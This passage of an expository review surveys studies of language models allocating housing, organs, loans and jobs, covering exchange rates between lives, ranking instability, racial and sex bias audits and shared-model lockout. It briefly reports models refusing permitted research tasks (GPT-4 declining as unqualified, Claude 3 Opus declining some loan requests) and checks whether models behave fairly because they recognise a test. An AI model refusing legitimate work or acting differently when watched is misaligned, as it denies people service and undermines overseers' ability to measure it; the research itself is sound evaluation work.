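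The original question also differs from an allocation decision because the model picks which of two states of the world it would prefer, rather than deciding who is saved. The model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and compare what each implies about the world. News that a thousand people have recovered may be more surprising, or more welcome, in one country than in another. A prompt for an allocation decision would describe a fixed supply of treatment and what happens to people who don't receive it.

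Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted models' answers to open questions only moderately well. When asked, for example, which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce with many paintings to choose from.

### Do the exchange rates hold in other settings?

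Mazeika and colleagues checked their results by translating the questions, rephrasing them, adding typos, relabelling the options and placing them after long passages of code. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This is evidence that the broad ranking was stable, but much weaker evidence that the exchange rates were, because the logarithm turns small differences in utility into large differences in the rate. In the invented example, raising the American *b* from −0.15 to 0.20 would cut the rate from ten lives to about five. The fitted utilities ran from about −3 to 3, so shifting a few outcomes by that much would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds.

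*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task surrounding a question rather than the question's wording. Each model faced the same choice between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. It could reason at some length before answering "A" or "B". The study covered 50 outcomes and five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 122,500 choices from each model.

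The overall order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The models consistently preferred saving a life to receiving money, for example, and receiving money to being in debt. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between settings.

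These rates measure something slightly different from those in *Utility Engineering*, which works out how many lives balance one life. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide the utility of one outcome by that of another. Dividing by a utility close to zero produces huge ratios, which probably explains some of the most extreme shifts in their results, though the median is less affected.

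Models differed in how consistently they treated human life across settings. Qwen3-30B ranked saving and lengthening lives in seven world regions quite differently from one setting to another, with a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the two least similar settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lowest correlation was 0.96, but its trade-offs between lives and other things still shifted. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

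In a companion experiment on countries, changing the task had far more effect than rephrasing the question or changing the temperature. In the test with 50 outcomes, the bare question produced rankings further from the rest than any other setting except the Reddit post. Measurements taken with a bare question are therefore a poor guide to how a model will weigh people's claims while it drafts a case report.

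### What newer models show

Most tests of more recent models have still used forced choices. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes roughly equally. The test was informal and not peer reviewed, but it suggests that GPT-4o's unequal rates were not unique and that roughly equal rates are achievable. Arctotherium believes that xAI achieved them deliberately.

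The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses forced choices to test current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions concern prominent people, companies and countries, such as which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. They don't ask about saving lives, and a preference for one country's government over another's isn't evidence that the model values that country's citizens more. The method also excludes refusals, so if a model declined most comparisons, its preferences would still be ranked based on the few it answered.

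Trhlik's and Phan's studies of newer models don't show whether those models would choose "No preference" as uniformly as GPT-4o did. An institution could cheaply test for this by running Khan and colleagues' two scales on the model it plans to use, with its own case descriptions.

Further training might change the answers if they proved unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the citizens, six for each question, using profiles from US census data. Such training can replace one coherent set of preferences with another, but a public body would need real citizens to take part for the new preferences to have any authority.

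### What coherence establishes about fitness to allocate

An allocator whose choices form cycles has a serious defect. If it ranks Ali's claim above Beth's, Beth's above Carl's and Carl's above Ali's, the winner depends on the order in which it receives the files, and nobody can give Ali a reason for losing. High scores on budget tests make such failures less likely in tasks that closely resemble the tests, but they offer little assurance about messier work. *Street-Level AI* found that models' rankings of real homeless households changed from run to run.

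Coherence also makes a model easier to audit, even if its values are bad. If one utility function explains most of a model's choices, an auditor can estimate it and check how the model trades one group against another. A rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life is appalling, but it is specific enough that the auditor can ask the developer to explain and correct it. If the model's choices follow no stable pattern, the auditor has nothing so specific to object to. The auditor has to test the model in the setting where it will be used, because the rates can change with the task.

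Coherence is also not always necessary. When several people have equal claims, a public lottery is a respectable way to choose between them, and repeated draws will sometimes put Ali ahead of Beth and sometimes behind her. An official who used the lottery would fail a test that looks only for consistent preferences, while one who always chose Ali would pass.

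## Ranking homeless households for scarce housing

Federal policy requires American homelessness services to consider how vulnerable each household is, so they can't treat every claim to housing as equal and draw lots. Many use a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). According to *Street-Level AI*, more than a thousand North American communities have used it or one of its variants.

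Interviewers with little training ask single adults roughly 35 questions, including how long they have been without a permanent home, whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless, and whether they exchange sex for money. Families answer 54 questions and young people 41. A fixed rubric turns the answers into points, and households with more points get higher priority.

The score depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger about drugs, violence or mental illness. Critics also argue that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), a study of caseworkers in St. Louis, notes that use of the score has declined.

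Caseworkers consider the score but can depart from it. For example, a caseworker might know that a man who reported no health problems left hospital last week.

### Local justice

In 1992, the political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the way institutions in each field and place set their own priorities for scarce resources. Homelessness services put the households at greatest risk first, while medical triage often favours the patients likely to improve most. These rules come from political argument and long practice, and people in one field don't have to justify their rule to people in the other.

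A model therefore can't work out the right order from general ideas about fairness. It needs to know which rule the community has adopted, and even that may be unclear. Pokharel and colleagues describe caseworkers whose federal guidelines told them to put vulnerable households first, while their agencies' funding depended on how many households stayed out of homelessness. These goals can conflict, because the most vulnerable household may be the one an intensive service helps least.

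### Ten pairs of households

The first experiment in *Street-Level AI* tested which of these priorities models follow. It reused ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier study, in which 458 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, acted as caseworkers. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with support, and the other would get a place in an emergency shelter.

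A **need-first** choice gives the housing to the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and an **outcome-first** choice gives it to the one at lower risk. Suppose household X has a 70 per cent chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter stay and a 60 per cent chance after transitional housing, while household Y's chances are 40 and 15 per cent. A need-first choice gives the transitional housing to X, while an outcome-first choice gives it to Y, whose risk would fall by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for X.

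But lower risk doesn't always mean a larger benefit. If Y's chances were 20 and 15 per cent, X would gain more from the housing, yet the study's definition would still count choosing Y as outcome-first.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded. Each model judged every pair ten times in each of four versions of the task. At first GPT-4 refused on the grounds that it was not qualified, so the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose.

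When the models received only facts such as income, disability and number of children, they mostly gave the same answer each time they judged a pair. But like the human participants, they prioritized need in some pairs and outcomes in others. A family's chances would therefore depend on which other family it was compared with.

When the models were given only a risk estimate of low, medium or high for each household and service, each followed one principle almost all the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo prioritised need in 94 per cent of its choices, while the other seven prioritised outcomes.

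When the models were given both the facts and the risk estimates, nearly all of them moved towards the choices they had made from the estimates alone. Adding a risk estimate to the file could therefore change who got the housing, usually in favour of the lower-risk household, which is the opposite of the official priority. A service that adds predictions to its files needs to tell the model what to do with them.

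Risk estimates had also affected people, pushing undecided participants towards prioritising outcomes and strengthening the leanings of the rest. About a third of people also switched from prioritising need to prioritising outcomes after they were asked to predict what would happen to households. Asking the models to make their own predictions first had no comparable effect.

The study concludes that models behave much like people without expertise in this task. That is weak support for replacing caseworkers with a model, and ten pairs are too few to show how a model would handle a full waiting list.

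### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

The second experiment used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. Models are unreliable at ordering long lists, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and combined the answers into a ranking with a method called Rank Centrality.

Suppose a model prefers household A to B, A to C and B to C, each three times out of four. A visitor keeps moving between the households, and is more likely to move to a household the more often the model prefers it to the current one. From B, the visitor goes to A three times out of four and to C one time out of four. In the long run, the visitor spends 39 per cent of the time at A, 33 per cent at B and 28 per cent at C. These percentages are the households' scores, so A ranks first.

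The researchers used a random 40 per cent of the possible pairs, about 21,000 comparisons for the single adults and 97,000 for the families. The method needs far fewer when a model's preferences are reasonably stable, so a shortage of comparisons is unlikely to explain the results.

To keep the answers confidential, the researchers ran the models on their own computers. The large number of comparisons also limited them to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. They produced two rankings with each model and calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

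| | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If the service had housing for 100 of the 698 families, only about 20 families would be in the top 100 of both rankings, according to a rough calculation based on the correlation of 0.13. If the rankings were unrelated, about 14 families would be in both.

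The researchers also looked for the answers that most influenced each ranking. Few answers were among the most influential in both runs, and some of those raised a household's position in one run and lowered it in the other. For example, living in a car moved single adults up in one of Llama's rankings and down in the other. Missing answers also influenced the rankings of families and young people, so someone could have moved up or down the list just for declining to answer a painful question.

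### Agreement with the official scores

The models' rankings correlated weakly, if at all, with the official ones. Correlations with the VI-SPDAT ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, and Llama's were all negative. Correlations with a second local measure, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

Part of this result follows from the instability, since a ranking that changes so much between runs can't agree closely with any fixed order. The prompt may also have contributed, because it mentioned household need but asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not which was more vulnerable. A model that put outcomes first would tend to reverse the official order, which might explain Llama's negative correlations. A fairer test of whether models can apply the local rule would state it in the prompt.

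A model that disagrees with a flawed score isn't necessarily wrong. *Street-Level AI* acknowledges the VI-SPDAT's faults but argues that the decision to use it at least came from a social and political process. If a model departs from the score, somebody should be able to explain what it has improved.

The researchers also used the **area under the curve** (AUC) to measure how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive help. The AUC is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received the help above a randomly chosen one that didn't. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

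| | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

Only the VI-SPDAT's result for single adults stands out, but its margin of error overlaps with Llama's because just 68 of these adults received intensive help. For families and young people, the official scores did little better than chance.

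These figures are weak evidence against the models. Who gets housing also depends on whether a suitable place is free that week, which no ranking of vulnerability could predict. And a model that predicted past decisions perfectly would repeat any unfairness in them.

The disagreement between runs is stronger evidence against the two models, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the official scores or the caseworkers' decisions. It shows that they were unfit to rank these households from questionnaires, but not that larger models are, since those mostly repeated their answers in the ten pairs. The larger models did switch principles from pair to pair, so one might produce a stable ranking that follows no rule the community has adopted. A service could test this by running a larger open model on its own computers, with the local rule in the prompt.

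### How consistent are caseworkers?

Pokharel and colleagues offer indirect evidence of caseworkers' consistency from 12,715 households that entered the St. Louis system between 2007 and 2014. Services then had no explicit formula for setting priorities, so caseworkers relied more on their own judgment.

The researchers trained algorithms to predict which service each household received. They began with decision trees of at most four yes-or-no questions, to see how well simple rules of thumb could explain the decisions. They then used XGBoost, which combines many trees.

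| Predicting who received | AUC, short trees | AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers were highly consistent. The decisions did follow strong patterns, but predictable decisions aren't necessarily fair. For example, the short trees used the sex of the head of the household and tended to assign men to transitional housing. The researchers suggest that men may have had more disabilities, addictions or mental health problems, but a prejudice that most caseworkers shared would also have been easy to predict.

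The high AUCs in *Street-Level AI* aren't comparable with the low ones. XGBoost was trained on thousands of past decisions to predict new ones, whereas the language models and official scores ranked households by priority. The study also didn't give caseworkers the same file twice, which would have been the direct equivalent of running a model twice. Its results make it unlikely that caseworkers were as erratic as the two small models, but it has no comparable figure for them.

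Pokharel and colleagues also examined the roughly one in four decisions that the short trees predicted wrongly, and they treat these as uses of discretion. Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households that the trees had predicted would go to a shelter. According to a statistical model of outcomes, these households stood to gain more from the housing than a random group with the same prediction. Caseworkers sent another 749 households to a shelter when the trees had predicted transitional housing, and these households lost no more than a random group would have.

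Both groups were less vulnerable than average. Caseworkers seem to have made the usual choice for the neediest households and used their discretion where needs were less severe, often with good results. But some of these decisions may reflect only a full shelter or missing information, and nobody could observe how the same household would have done with the other service. Still, a model that replaced the caseworkers could lose some of this benefit even if it ranked households perfectly by vulnerability.

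### Kidneys and livers

Organ allocation is a firmer test of competence, because doctors can check whether a kidney suits a patient and whether a recipient survived. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether particular kidneys and candidates were compatible. The table shows how often each model was right. Sixty per cent of the pairs were incompatible, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 60 per cent.

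| | No criteria in the prompt | Criteria stated | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-4o rejected about half of the compatible pairs without stated criteria and 12 per cent with them. Claude showed the opposite trade-off. Given the criteria, it approved no incompatible pairs but rejected half of the compatible ones. In practice, such a rejection could deprive a patient of a usable kidney.

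Murray and colleagues also had the models rank 15 candidates for each kidney, with and without the information needed to judge compatibility. First place earned 14 points and last place earned none, so the average was 7. Without the medical information, the average for Asian candidates rose from 6.0 to 8.4 with Claude and from 6.7 to 7.6 with GPT-4o. Women also moved up with both models, although the models' written reasons showed no preference for them. The paper's text reports the same shifts for Gemini, but its appendix table shows the reverse.

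These results can't show how much bias patients would face, because only 25 candidates were Asian and no transplant service would hide the medical facts. They do show that a model may favour a group when there is no good reason to prefer anyone. According to the paper's abstract, some preferences reversed when the models had to choose one recipient instead of ranking everyone.

Some choices between patients depend on more than medical facts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between patients in 14 imaginary pairs who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when only the number of dependants differed, most people chose the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

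The models were also much more uniform than people. About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers over 60 runs. This consistency would be useful in an allocator if somebody had approved the values behind it. It was a drawback when the models could choose to flip a coin, because they rarely did so, even in cases that divided people. A service that wants lots drawn between equal claims may therefore have to define a tie itself. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them more likely to express indecision, but they still didn't match people's pattern of uncertainty.

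The most favourable results come from liver transplants. *The AI Agent in the Room* (Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues, 2024) proposed an AI version of the committee that decides which patients join the waiting list. The full study was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Four copies of a language model play a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. They review a summary of the patient's case and recommend for or against a transplant.

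*Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026) reports that the system's accuracy was 98.2 per cent for identifying patients with conditions that rule out a transplant, 94.9 per cent for survival benefit at six months and 92.0 per cent for survival benefit at one year. The paper describes such systems as close to clinical maturity.

That judgement looks premature given the test's design. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the Toronto hospital network behind the study, explains that the real patients had all received transplants and that the researchers had simulated the ineligible ones. Most liver recipients live for at least a year, so a system that approved every real patient would also score highly. The test included no patients whom a human committee had wrongly rejected, so it couldn't show whether the AI committee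 would have approved them. It also covered only who should join the waiting list, not who should get the next liver.

The errors were concentrated among patients with cancer or complicated histories, the cases where a committee would most want help. The system also recommended transplants slightly less often for women and for Hispanic and multiracial patients. UHN is now evaluating the system at several centres in different countries. Divya Sharma, one of the senior researchers, says in York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* that the transplant team must keep final responsibility.

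Human decisions show disparities too. MIT describes an analysis of more than 160,000 American transplant candidates. The odds that doctors would accept an organ offer were lower for Black patients than for white patients, by 7 per cent for livers and 20 per cent for lungs. The data don't establish that clinicians' bias was the main cause.

A language model can help investigate such gaps without choosing patients. In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2025) used one to extract social and psychological facts from the clinical notes of 3,704 patients whom a San Francisco hospital had assessed for liver transplants. Individual social or psychological problems were associated with a 5 to 14 percentage point lower chance of joining the waiting list, and together they accounted for 43 per cent of the disparity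 affecting Asian patients. They recommend more help with finding carers, treating addiction and supporting mental health, which could improve a patient's chances before the committee meets.

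## Choosing between applicants for loans and jobs

Researchers can test loan and hiring decisions for discrimination with a **correspondence audit**. They submit applications that are identical except for one detail, usually a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and compare the replies. Any systematic difference must come from that detail. Researchers can rarely tell from transplant records why one group of patients fares worse than another, because the patients differ in many ways at once.

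Economists devised these audits for human employers, who would notice if they received the same CV twice under different names. A language model doesn't remember one separate request when it answers the next, so researchers can give it the same file twice with one word changed. They can also put two candidates in one prompt, swap their order and see whether the model's choice changes.

### A mortgage experiment from 2024

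In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) applied the method to mortgages. They took 1,000 real American applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The prompt also listed the applicant's income and debts, the loan amount and the property value. They asked whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer, from 3 to 10 per cent in half-point steps.

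GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same file, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount. The gaps were wider for applicants with weak credit. At a score of 654, a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would have paid about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

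The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval gaps varied more between models. Llama 3 8B had none because it approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74 per cent of those about a Black applicant. When it did not answer, it often explained that race should not be a factor. If a lender used the model, these missing answers could make Black applicants wait longer than white applicants for a decision.

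Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in the prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried names and cities that hint at it. They tested whether an added instruction would reduce the gaps when the prompt did state race.

| Information in the prompt | Gap in approvals (points) | Gap in interest rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | none detected | 0.14 |
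| Race, with a reminder to obey fair lending laws | about 2.5 | about 0.25 |
| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| The state's city with the most or least Black population | none detected | 0.06 |

The plain instruction worked better than the legal one, and it costs a lender nothing. But Black applicants still got more expensive loans, so a lender that checked only approvals would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem. The test also doesn't show whether the instruction would remove the smaller gap that applicants' names produced, which is the more likely problem in practice.

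An audit can also miss differences in how close each decision was, because two applicants can both be approved even though one was much nearer to being denied. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a mortgage study, restricts a model to two tokens, one for approval and one for denial, then compares both the model's answers and how strongly it favoured them.

### Hiring audits of newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in their preprint *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that language models' racial bias in hiring has reversed direction since 2023. They tested 14 models using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each job, they invented four pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but different names, and asked each model to say yes or no to a phone interview.

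The gap depends only on pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. In 953 of the 24,024 pairs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, only the candidate with the typically white name got a yes, and in 443 only the candidate with the typically Black name did. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white candidates. The table shows the gap for a selection of models, along with the equivalent for sex. A negative gap means that the model favoured Black candidates or women.

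| | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | none detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | none detected |

No tested model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates or men. The largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

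They suggest that developers' later training methods caused the reversal, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. A model's age alone can't explain the results, because Claude 3 Haiku showed no racial gap in hiring, while two other Claude 3 models charged Black borrowers more in the mortgage experiment. The task, and whether the file states the applicant's race or only contains clues to it, may matter as much as the model's generation.

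An average gap can also hide how often a name changed the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent), but most of these differences cancelled out across the two groups. The candidates who were turned down in those pairs still missed an interview because of a name.

Earlier hiring audits also disagreed about the direction of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a review by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), cites two peer-reviewed conference papers, An and colleagues (2024) and Armstrong and colleagues (2024), as finding penalties against minority applicants. It cites Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) as finding favouritism towards women and minorities. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates but penalised them when setting salaries one person at a time. Veldanda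 and colleagues (2023), whom Gao and colleagues discuss, detected no bias by race or sex. These studies used different models, CVs and questions, so the published results don't show which difference mattered.

### Two candidates side by side

Comparing candidates directly adds a possible source of error, because one of them has to come first in the prompt. Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 situations for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American policy institute, published the report. Rozado released every prompt and answer, so people who don't share the institute's outlook can check his results.

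The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In half of the situations, the person chosen gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage, a tenancy or an organ transplant, and in the other half they faced a loss such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Ten of the 20 models had written the documents about the candidates. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and stated sexes swapped, so every document belonged once to a man and once to a woman.

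| | Percentage of choices |
|---|---|
| Women, for something good, with sex stated | 56.4 |
| Women, for something good, with names only | 54.1 |
| Women, for something bad, with sex stated | 48.7 |
| Whoever came first, for something good | 57.2 |

A fair model would have scored 50 per cent in every row. Most of the models favoured women for good outcomes, though not significantly in the two medical situations. They were only slightly less likely to choose women for layoffs and evictions, which suggests that they did not simply rate women more highly. The effect of order also weakened or disappeared for bad outcomes.

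Ethnicity had much less effect. Most models showed no significant ethnic difference in good outcomes, and no model showed one in bad outcomes. Across all the models, white candidates won good outcomes slightly less often, but this difference vanished when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names. Since the original prompts stated ethnicity and some involved mortgages, the small effect is some evidence that the large gap of 2024 has not persisted in newer models. This evidence is indirect because the report pools the ethnicity results across situations.

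Rozado recommends hiding names and other signs of group membership, while still tracking how each group fares. Removing the stated sex helped only a little because the names still revealed it. To counter the order effect, he recommends asking the model repeatedly, with the candidates in random order, and averaging its answers. Otherwise, an office that submits applications in alphabetical order would give Adams an advantage over Young every time.

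The choice between rating people one at a time and comparing them might itself create bias. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 12 invented files in each field. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed.

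The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Being listed first moved a candidate up by an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any the researchers found for race or sex.

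The researchers also checked whether the models were behaving well because they recognised a test. When a prompt showed four identical files under different names, the models always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore wrote disguised versions in which the files also differed in quality. The models described only 2 per cent of these as bias tests, and their rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

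This is the best evidence that current models treat names fairly, but it comes from a preprint with few files. The study could have missed small penalties in the lending and triage rankings, and it didn't test stated race, photographs or dialect.

### How human recruiters and lenders compare

The case for delegation requires models to discriminate less than the people they would replace. The best-known audit of recruiters, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), found that CVs with typically white names got about 50 per cent more callbacks. According to Gao and colleagues, the gap was 3.2 percentage points, from a base of 6.5 per cent for typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) puts the racial gap they found at 2.1 points and notes that it varied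 greatly between employers. The gap was 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation.

By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as biased as large employers, and several newer models are less so. But percentage points can mislead when success rates differ. A gap of 3.2 points reduces an applicant's chances by a third if the favoured group's callback rate is 9.7 per cent, but by only about 6 per cent if that rate is 56 per cent. The average also includes employers who discriminate very little, and who might discriminate more if they switched to a model.

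Human mortgage lenders set a harder standard for language models to meet. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that differences in recorded risk factors, such as credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in denials. They estimate the rest at 1 to 2 percentage points and attribute at least some of it to risks missing from their data. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same for their loans. Conventional automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

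In slides presented in January 2026, Bowen and colleagues compared the interest rates on 1,000 loans that real lenders had approved with the rates GPT-4 Turbo suggested. They adjusted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property.

| | Extra interest for Black borrowers (points) |
|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 0.43 |

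Only the last figure differs significantly from zero. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the extra charge was apparently not justified financially. When race was hidden from the model, its decisions were about as even-handed as the lenders'. That is acceptable, but it gives lenders no reason to switch to the model.

The model did not clearly judge risk better, either. Its suggested rates predicted which borrowers would fall behind, but they added nothing detectable once the researchers took the credit score into account. In an earlier version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues reported that the model agreed with lenders on 92.3 per cent of approval decisions. Lenders had approved 92 per cent of the applications, so a rule that approved everyone would have agreed with them about as often.

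Hiding race and sex doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose conventional software used neither. The software overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. The researchers show that including race and sex would correct these errors, but then two people with the same finances could get different terms because of their race or sex. A lender has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and the law may limit that choice.

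Averages can mislead regulators as well as lenders. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied more than 4 million real applications that the hiring company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. The company used conventional machine learning, not a language model, to score how applicants played online games, which included no questions about race. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when the researchers examined each job separately, nearly 11 per cent of the positions failed it for Black applicants.

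### When every firm uses the same model

Even a model that discriminates less than most recruiters could do harm if every employer used it. Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that gives the same answer about an applicant every time, the chance is one in ten. If they use different models, but half of each model's mistakes come from a fault that all ten share, the chance is still about one in twenty.

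Creel and Hellman (2022) warned that an algorithm shared across a sector, which they called an "algorithmic leviathan", can shut people out of that whole sector. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) described this as a common concern and showed theoretically that a shared algorithm could also make the labour market worse overall.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* argues that models' shared biases also make some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere.

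In pymetrics' records of real applicants, 4 per cent of the people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would produce. Some employers used the same model, but the pattern also appeared across different pymetrics models. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Every applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models.

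By contrast, the rejections in Kline, Rose and Walters's data closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison isn't exact, since those applicants were fictitious and real ones probably differ more in ability. Some people in the pymetrics data may also have received ten negative recommendations because they were unsuited to all ten jobs, so the data show that rejections clustered but not how many were mistakes.

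Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the lockout argument doesn't account for the number of jobs. Raghavan had written about the danger in 2021. If three people apply for two jobs, one won't be hired, whether or not the firms share a ranking. If they do share one, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had rejected. More people get work under separate models only if there are more jobs to fill.

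When lenders share a model, its mistakes can reduce the number of people who get credit, because a bank can often lend to everyone who passes its threshold. Where the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model doesn't change how many applicants miss out, but it could leave the same person without work year after year.

Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to add some randomness to their screening, so that more applicants reach a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this helps applicants much unless it also changes who gets the job. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

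Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. When employers use several different models, one can correct another's mistakes, and employers are more likely to try an unfamiliar kind of candidate and learn from the result. A single system that combined all those models could do at least as well as the separate models, and often better, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

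## Agents that divide money, bargain and buy for their users

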